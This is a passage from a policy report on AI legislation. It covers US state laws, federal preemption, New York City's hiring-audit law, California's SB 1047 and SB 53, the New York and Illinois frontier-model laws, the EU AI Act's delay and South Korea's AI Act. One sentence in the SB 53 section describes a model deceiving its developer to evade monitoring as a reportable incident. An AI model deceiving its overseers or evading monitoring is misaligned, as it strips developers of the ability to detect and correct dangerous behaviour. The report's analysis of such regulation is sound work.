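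*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in 32 final votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Early votes split the parties little, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on all subjects. Democrats were more likely to support bills that protected consumers. States were also less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment or inflation was rising, which the study attributes to legislators' worry about seeming to neglect jobs. Youngkin's veto, with its emphasis on jobs, fits both findings.

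Jacobson and colleagues describe a tactic they call subsystem shopping, in which sponsors attach a new issue to the established field where it will meet the least resistance. Connecticut and New Jersey put rules for automated decisions into privacy law, and many states wrote chatbot bills as child protection. Legislators who wanted to regulate AI had reason to do this even if they had not noticed Colorado's problems.

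### The executive order and preemption

Federal pressure on the states began before Trump's executive order. In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans were circulating similar language again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

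On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That part was the money the programme did not spend on building networks. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of what was wrong with state laws.

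This is coercion in Shipan and Volden's sense, but it came too late to explain the main cases. Virginia's veto, Texas's rewrite and Connecticut's second failure all happened at least six months before the order. The moratorium cannot explain HB 149 either, because Capriglione filed the bill two months before the House voted on the moratorium.

The order could have influenced the 2026 legislative sessions. Bloomberg Government reports that White House efforts to preempt state laws helped persuade legislatures to settle for disclosure. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them sponsored by Republicans. These accounts can both be right, because a threat aimed at "onerous" laws gives legislators a reason to write milder laws rather than none. The White House also said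 it would not target laws that protect children or prevent fraud, so bills protecting minors from chatbots were among the safest to pass. But states had enacted five chatbot laws before the order, so it could have encouraged that trend but not started it.

By June the administration had given no sign of withholding money from any state, according to ABC News. It had gone to court only once, when the Justice Department joined xAI's existing suit against Colorado. Colorado then repealed its AI law, which may have made the federal threat look stronger to legislators in other states than it was, because Colorado had started on the replacement before the department acted.

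Federal pressure continued after the repeal. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about AI and state law. Under the proposal, a state law that makes a company alter its AI's truthful output forces the company to deceive consumers, which federal law bans. The state law is therefore "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so.

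The second step is the weak one because a company that corrects a hiring score for undervaluing older applicants has not obviously deceived anyone, and it could tell its customers about the correction. EPIC, which has opposed each federal move, also argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the statement names Colorado's revised Act, although the Act no longer has a duty that could force a company to change its AI's output. So a state may still face federal opposition after narrowing its law to avoid it.

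By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Key members of both parties criticised it. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

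The FRONTIER Act would threaten laws like Colorado's much less than the executive order did. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) ties this ban to catastrophic risks from frontier models. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply general laws such as those on discrimination. The Denver retailer would therefore still have to obey state law on hiring software.

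In November Trahan went further and proposed what she called floor preemption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Broadband Breakfast expects the debate to depend on wording like this. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law is more protective, which is hard when one law requires audits and the other requires notices.

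Uncertainty about preemption may matter to legislators as much as any statute. The illustrative calculation about risky bills used r for the chance that a later legislature repeals a law or a court strikes it down. Threats of preemption raise r for every state at once, and most for broad laws. They could produce a shift towards disclosure in 2027 that looks exactly like a reaction to Colorado's repeal.

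### New York City's audit law

None of these explanations involves evidence about whether audits work, though some exists from New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

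The audit compares selection rates. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. But the city's law does not forbid employers to use a tool with a low ratio. It also requires audits only for sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool like the Denver retailer's, which passed older applicants at half the rate of younger ones, could get a perfect audit result.

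In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 by having 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3 percent.

Those figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides whether that is the case. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit report uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or is ignoring them. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results chose not to publish.

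The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, released an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three quarters of them to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

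This is the best available evidence on the outcomes of mandatory bias audits, and it is discouraging, but it is stronger evidence about coverage and enforcement than about auditing. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them, and the city mostly waited for complaints from applicants who had no way of knowing that software had rejected them. A legislature that learned from this would define the covered tools more broadly and pay someone to check compliance. Colorado's 2024 Act avoided part of the problem because it covered any system that assisted in a decision and could alter the outcome, but it too would have relied on a small enforcement budget.

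There is little sign that New York's experience drove the choices in Virginia, Texas or Connecticut. The comptroller's findings came out after all the 2025 sessions, and governors' public arguments were about cost and competition.

The New York evidence also counts against requiring notices, the alternative most legislatures chose. The students found even fewer notices than audits, even though a notice is much cheaper to produce. Colorado's 2026 Act should do somewhat better, since its test covers any tool whose output is more than a minor factor in a decision, so fewer employers will be able to decide they are exempt. Colorado's attorney general will still have to find the companies that send no notice, and the applicants those companies reject will not know to complain.

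## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the laws that followed

Colorado-style laws govern employers, banks and others that use AI to make decisions about people. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 to address a different danger, that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, could help someone cause mass casualties or cause them on its own. The bill covered the few companies that build such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that share much of SB 53's text.

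### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model would have taken over responsibility for it only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would still have had to consider what the modified copy might do.

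The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Developers would have had to:

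- protect a model against theft and misuse before they began to train it
- be able to shut down training and every copy under their control
- write and follow a safety protocol, and publish it with redactions
- test each model before release, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
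- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

As in Colorado's Act, the central duty was reasonable care, but here the harm was a catastrophe instead of discrimination.

The attorney general could have sued a developer for damages, including punitive damages, and for penalties based on the cost of training. If a model cost $200 million to train, a violation that injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety could have cost its developer up to $20 million the first time and $60 million after that. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similar models.

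### The dispute over the bill and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. OpenAI opposed it, Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* on the legal site Lawfare. Anthropic gave it cautious support, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Researchers were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

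Much of the argument was about open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run and modify the model and nobody can recall the copies. SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but the developer would still have had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions posed no unreasonable risk. Opponents thought this would discourage companies from publishing models. Supporters thought a company should not publish a model if it had good reason to think someone could use it to cause a catastrophe.

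Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. He wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

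However, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". In his message he did not criticise the bill's liability provisions, shutdown requirement or audits, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings could have led legislators to follow Colorado's approach. After the veto, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that legislators would focus on broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's in 2025. Those bills failed, but California and New York both passed bills on frontier models that year.

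### From the expert group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state find another approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft report in March 2025 and, after public comment, a final report on June 17, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

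*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which the law gives the government and the public more information about what developers are doing. Developers would disclose the risks they find and how they respond. They would also have to report incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. Employees could safely report dangerous conduct even if it broke no law. The report also recommended assessments by outside parties and thresholds that the state could revise. It did not endorse any bill.

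Supporters of SB 1047 had thought the risks were already serious enough to justify preventive duties. The expert group found the evidence for some of the worst risks unclear but growing, and it responded to Newsom's demand for evidence by recommending rules that would produce more. A legislature could later use that evidence to justify stronger duties or to decide that it did not need them.

The Senate passed Wiener's SB 53 by 37 to 0 on May 28, before the expert group's final report, but the bill gained its main safety rules later, in the Assembly. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) traced the bill's history from SB 1047 and the veto to the expert group and then to SB 53's "narrower, transparency-focused approach". This is unusually direct evidence that a failed bill shaped a later one, though both came from the same state and sponsor.

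The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped its training-cost test and reserved most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do if it does, and how they protect its weights. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

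Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the company could not have released the model until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, and a court could have reviewed its judgement. Under SB 53, the company must follow its own framework and publish a summary of the assessment. If the framework allows release with certain safeguards, the law does not prevent the release.

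SB 53 also covers fewer incidents. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, it must report the theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and it has 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and so materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

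SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of care. Legislators wrote in the introductory findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but nothing in the law requires due care. Wiener ended one social media message about the bill with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law, because SB 53 leaves existing rights in place.

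### What the veto changed

SB 53 did little to answer Newsom's stated objections. He had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by size and cost, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and concentrates on even fewer companies, since a developer must also have large revenues. Its coverage also doesn't depend on whether a model makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. It does meet his demand for evidence, and the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

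The provisions that disappeared were the ones companies had most reason to fight, including liability, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual audits to SB 53, to start in 2030, and said the audits would carry out the expert group's recommendation on outside assessments. Legislators removed the audits on September 5, a week before the Assembly's final vote. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that the removal weakened OpenAI's claim that such rules stifle innovation.

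According to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the late changes came from talks among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who had asked for particular edits. Anthropic gave technical help and became the first major developer to endorse the bill. The trade group TechNet also held talks with Wiener but was still officially listed as an opponent that month, as was the California Chamber of Commerce.

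So legislators probably learned more from the politics of Newsom's veto than from his stated reasons. They knew he might not sign a bill that industry strongly opposed. Newsom had commissioned the expert report, which helped them because he could hardly say that a law based on it was not informed by evidence.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature initially kept much of the design of California's vetoed bill. In June 2025, less than nine months after the veto, it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Like SB 1047, the act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators had, however, removed an audit requirement from an earlier draft.

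Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill and reportedly threatened either to replace its whole text with California's new law or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislative leaders won some concessions before she signed it in December 2025, on the understanding that they would pass a rewritten version the next year.

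The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with definitions and duties that mostly match SB 53 word for word. It drops the ban on risky releases but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write new reporting rules. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

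Hochul could insist on California's text because another governor had already signed it. Like the court-approved wording in Hinkle's study, it was also safe to borrow, since large developers would have to comply with it from January 2026 anyway. Hochul had a further reason to match California because President Trump had issued his executive order against state AI laws earlier that month, and a single standard in several states is harder to attack as a patchwork.

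Gounardes has since tried to restore some of what the rewrite removed. In May 2026 he introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would require annual checks by outside verifiers, and a second bill to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The second bill would close a gap in the California design, which lets a company comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

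### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It was the third state law on frontier models and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars auditor payments that depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

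| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, final 2026 text) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
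| Published safety plan | Yes, redacted | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
| Limits on release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Must follow own framework | Must follow own framework | Must follow own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
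| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general can sue for damages | None added | None added | None added |

The Illinois audit resembles the one in SB 1047 but is a weaker check. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with all of a developer's safety duties, including taking reasonable care and withholding dangerous models. Illinois has no such duties, so its auditor checks whether the company has published what it must and followed its own framework, which means a company with a lax framework could pass. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A first violation can cost at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

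Even so, the audits may reveal violations that would go unnoticed under SB 53. California's attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework but may have no way to find out about the breach unless an employee comes forward. An auditor in Illinois will see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises, so the value of the audits will depend partly on how companies use those powers.

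Illinois also protected its audit requirement from weaker federal standards. A developer can comply with the state law by meeting a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent outside audits.

### What later bills borrowed from SB 1047

Officials outside California have mostly named the enacted laws as their models. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) traces Illinois's SB 315 to California and New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine groups the three states' laws as one "template" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Although the New York and Illinois laws contain wording from SB 1047, there is little sign that legislators in either state publicly cited the bill as a warning or a source.

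Some of the California wording in New York's law came through SB 53. California's vetoed 2024 bill listed "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, a natural example for that state. The same phrase is in SB 53 and in the findings of New York's law, though wildfires are a much smaller concern in New York.

Other passages of SB 1047 are missing from SB 53 but appear in the New York or Illinois law. Under SB 1047, the 72-hour reporting period began when a developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. Both states' laws contain those words. SB 1047 also required auditors to assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and required the lead auditor to sign the results. The audit section of the Illinois law contains the same phrase and signature rule.

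Matches this specific are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Illinois drafters may not have copied SB 1047 directly, since the text could have come through early drafts of the RAISE Act or the July 2025 version of SB 53, both of which included audits. Either way, the vetoed bill remained a source of text for later bills, as Washington's failed privacy bill did.

Illinois legislators also considered closer copies of SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) had the same title as California's law. It would have created "ILCompute", a counterpart to CalCompute, the public computing cluster that California first proposed in SB 1047.

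Later bills on liability have mainly sought to protect companies from it. In 2025 a California proposal, SB 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, giving them a defence against some lawsuits. In February 2026 Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Under his bill, a developer that published a safety protocol would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill uses SB 1047's terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" for nearly the opposite purpose.

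### The veto or more capable models

These laws might have passed regardless of what happened to SB 1047, because AI models became more capable. In SB 53's findings, the legislature cited advances in capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks, and Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed to worrying jumps in capability that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported in their own models. AI incidents are a less convincing explanation, because the findings in the California and New York laws do not name any.

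Growing AI capabilities help to explain why three states passed laws within a year, but not why those laws are weaker than SB 1047. Legislators responding only to greater danger would have had reason to keep the preventive duties or add to them. Instead, the duties disappeared in California after one governor's veto and in New York after another governor threatened a veto.

Company practice is a stronger rival explanation for the shift to disclosure. By 2025 the major developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53's findings describe this as an industry best practice. A law that required frameworks therefore required little new work from those companies and held their competitors to the same standard. Legislators might have chosen that design even without the veto, because it was the easiest to pass. But they could have chosen it in 2024 too, and they instead passed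 SB 1047 by large margins and turned to disclosure only after the veto.

The return of audits in Illinois fits both accounts. Models were more capable by 2026, and Illinois could build on two enacted laws without having to defend the whole design. Pritzker blamed federal inaction, saying Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Springfield Business Journal). Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so they had some reason to think companies would apply the rules nationwide.

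No statistical test can separate these explanations, because there are only three adopters and all have Democratic governors. But the timing and the documents suggest that the veto was a major reason California dropped liability and preventive duties, and that Hochul then used SB 53's text to remove a preventive duty in New York. Illinois still adopted an audit requirement 21 months after the veto.

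Neither New York nor Illinois could have learned from SB 53's results, because the law had been in force only a few months. California's emergency services office must publish summaries of incident reports starting January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

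## The delay of the EU's AI Act and its effect on other countries

The state laws on frontier models grew out of one California bill. Legislators outside the United States have more often looked to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's most demanding rules before they had applied to anyone. Colorado repealed its law at the same stage, but the EU kept nearly all of the Act's text.

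### Risk tiers and the first timetable

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and heavily regulates high-risk systems. For chatbots, deepfakes and similar uses, companies mainly have to tell people that AI is involved. The Act leaves systems with little or no risk alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

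A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes employment, education, credit and law enforcement. If a shop in Lyon bought the Denver retailer's hiring software, Annex III would cover it. The software's maker would have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, design the software so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate.

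The rules were due to start in stages:

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban from December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, but AI generators already on sale had until December 2, 2026 to mark their output |
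| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

### How the EU came to postpone the high-risk rules

The EU expected companies to meet the high-risk rules mainly by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows them, the authorities presume it complies with the law. Without the standards, a maker of hiring software knows the software must be accurate, but not how to measure accuracy or how much is enough.

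The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025.

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that the new dates would depend on when the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. The rules would apply to Annex III uses six months after that confirmation, and no later than December 2, 2027. They would apply to products twelve months after it, and no later than August 2, 2028. If the Commission had given its confirmation on January 1, 2027, the hiring software would have had to comply by July 1.

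Companies would have found it hard to plan around a date that depended on a future announcement. Two committees of the European Parliament rejected the idea by 101 votes to 9 on March 18, 2026, and asked for fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, failed to agree in April, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported, but reached a deal on May 7. The deal made the Commission's latest possible dates the fixed ones. The Commission said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that this timing would help ensure that standards were in place before the rules applied.

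The Parliament approved the deal on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on June 29, and it came into force on July 27, six days before the Annex III rules would have started.

National Law Review warned organisations not to read the amendment as a broad pause, and most of the Act continued. The EU also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent or that create child sexual abuse material. But it loosened some rules unrelated to standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the definition of a safety component and moves AI in machinery out of most of the Act. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to support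 that understanding.

The delay also exempts more products. If a company starts selling a type of high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act already contained a version of this exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to start selling Annex III systems under it. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt indefinitely if its design does not change significantly.

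By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same name. She argues that EU rules spread in two ways. Companies that sell in Europe often follow EU rules everywhere, because making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. Governments elsewhere pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already follow the EU's rules want their local rivals to face them too.

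The effect requires the EU to have a large market, a preference for strict rules, and authorities able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it hard or expensive to treat Europe separately. Only the second route is policy diffusion, since the first requires no action by other governments. The Commission clearly hoped for influence abroad, and its overview page, *AI Act*, says that the Act positions Europe "to play a leading role globally".

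Under Bradford's theory, strict EU rules spread to other countries once the EU enforces them, so postponing the AI Act should weaken its influence abroad until the rules apply. Companies that do not yet have to comply in Europe have little reason to follow the same rules elsewhere or to lobby their own governments for matching laws. But the EU set a new date rather than repealing the rules, so companies that design products years ahead will probably still prepare for them.

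The EU also delayed the part of the Act that companies were probably least likely to apply outside Europe. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and a developer would find it very expensive to train a separate model for Europe. The maker of a hiring tool, which falls under the delayed rules, could more easily keep extra records and add human checks for its European customers alone.

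Governments had different reasons to copy the Act, so they will probably react to the delay in different ways. A government that wanted easier trade with Europe now has less reason to hurry. For one that copied the Act because of the EU's reputation as a regulator, the delay makes it look like a riskier model to follow. A government that was waiting for evidence of the Act's effects still has none on the high-risk rules, and will have to wait at least 16 months longer.

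### South Korea's grace period

South Korea is the most useful case because its AI law resembles the EU's and it softened that law at about the same time as the EU did. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on January 22, 2026. IAPP saw some EU influence in how the law classifies AI by risk and handles human oversight, record-keeping and transparency, but noted that people in the field considered it less prescriptive than the EU's.

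The Korean law regulates "high-impact" AI in ten areas, including hiring, loans, health care and criminal investigation. According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act*, a system is not high-impact if a person intervenes in the final decision. The Lyon shop's software would therefore probably not be high-impact in South Korea if managers made the final choice, but it would still be high-risk in the EU. Safety duties apply to the largest models only if they meet three tests, one of which is training with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model met the tests and no domestic service was high-impact.

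Fines under South Korea's AI Act are at most 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised not to impose any for at least a year, and during this grace period it won't investigate companies except in extreme cases, such as deaths. Min called the result "largely an empty shell" in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* and quoted the science ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

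The dates rule out the EU's decision as the origin of the grace period:

- On February 25, 2025, industry representatives called for a grace period of two to three years at a parliamentary hearing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.
- In June the ministry told the new president's planning team that it might suspend fines, as Yoo (2025), in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*, reported.
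- On September 8 the ministry presented a draft decree with a guidance period before fines, according to Asia Business Daily.
- On November 12 the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* opened for public comment, with a grace period of at least one year.
- On November 19 the European Commission proposed its own delay.

Korean officials could have followed the European debate before then, since companies there were publicly asking for a pause by the summer of 2025. But a Commission spokesman ruled out a pause that July, so Korea was not following an EU decision.

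In its first decision after the Commission's proposal, South Korea kept companies' obligations in place. On December 24, 2025, the ministry rejected calls to suspend them and said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, Yoo reported. The EU was postponing the duties themselves, while South Korea postponed only the penalties, so it persisted with its law at little cost to the companies.

The delay may have made South Korea's AI law easier to present at home. Digital Today wrote that South Korea was the first country to enforce such a law because the EU's Act would not take effect until 2027. That was an exaggeration, because the EU's bans and its rules for general-purpose models already applied. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters the law was "not about boasting that we are the first in the world".

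The EU's choices could have more effect on what Korea does next. Korean officials said in January 2026 that they might extend the grace period, which ends in January 2027, depending on how international standards and market conditions developed. On December 8, 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it, according to Kim (2026) in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The government had not yet decided. Employers argued that the criteria for the transparency duty were unclear and that the detailed rules on high-impact AI were not final. In a survey presented to parliament in January 2026, only 2 percent of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing to comply.

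Korean members of parliament have been less cautious than the ministry. Ahn (2026) reported for the news site iNews24 that they introduced nine bills to change the law between June 22 and August 3, 2026, while the EU was completing its amendment. Some would relax the rules, for instance by no longer requiring labels for simple photo edits. Others are stricter. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, another would make companies limit what AI agents may do, and a third would extend the high-impact category to software that assigns work to employees. These are only proposals, but they don't suggest that the EU's delay discouraged legislators.

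### Canada, Brazil, Japan and Vietnam

Other countries made their main decisions on both sides of the Commission's proposal.

| Country | Main decision | Timing against November 19, 2025 | EU features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill lapsed on January 6, 2025 | Ten months before | Strict duties for "high-impact" AI |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill on December 10, 2024 | Eleven months before | Bans, high-risk tier, impact assessments |
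| Japan | Parliament passed a law on May 28, 2025 | Six months before | Almost none |
| South Korea | Grace period on fines, published November 12, 2025 | One week before | High-impact tier, labels, extra duties for the largest models |
| Vietnam | National Assembly passed a law on December 10, 2025 | Three weeks after | Risk tiers, duties for high-risk AI, labels |

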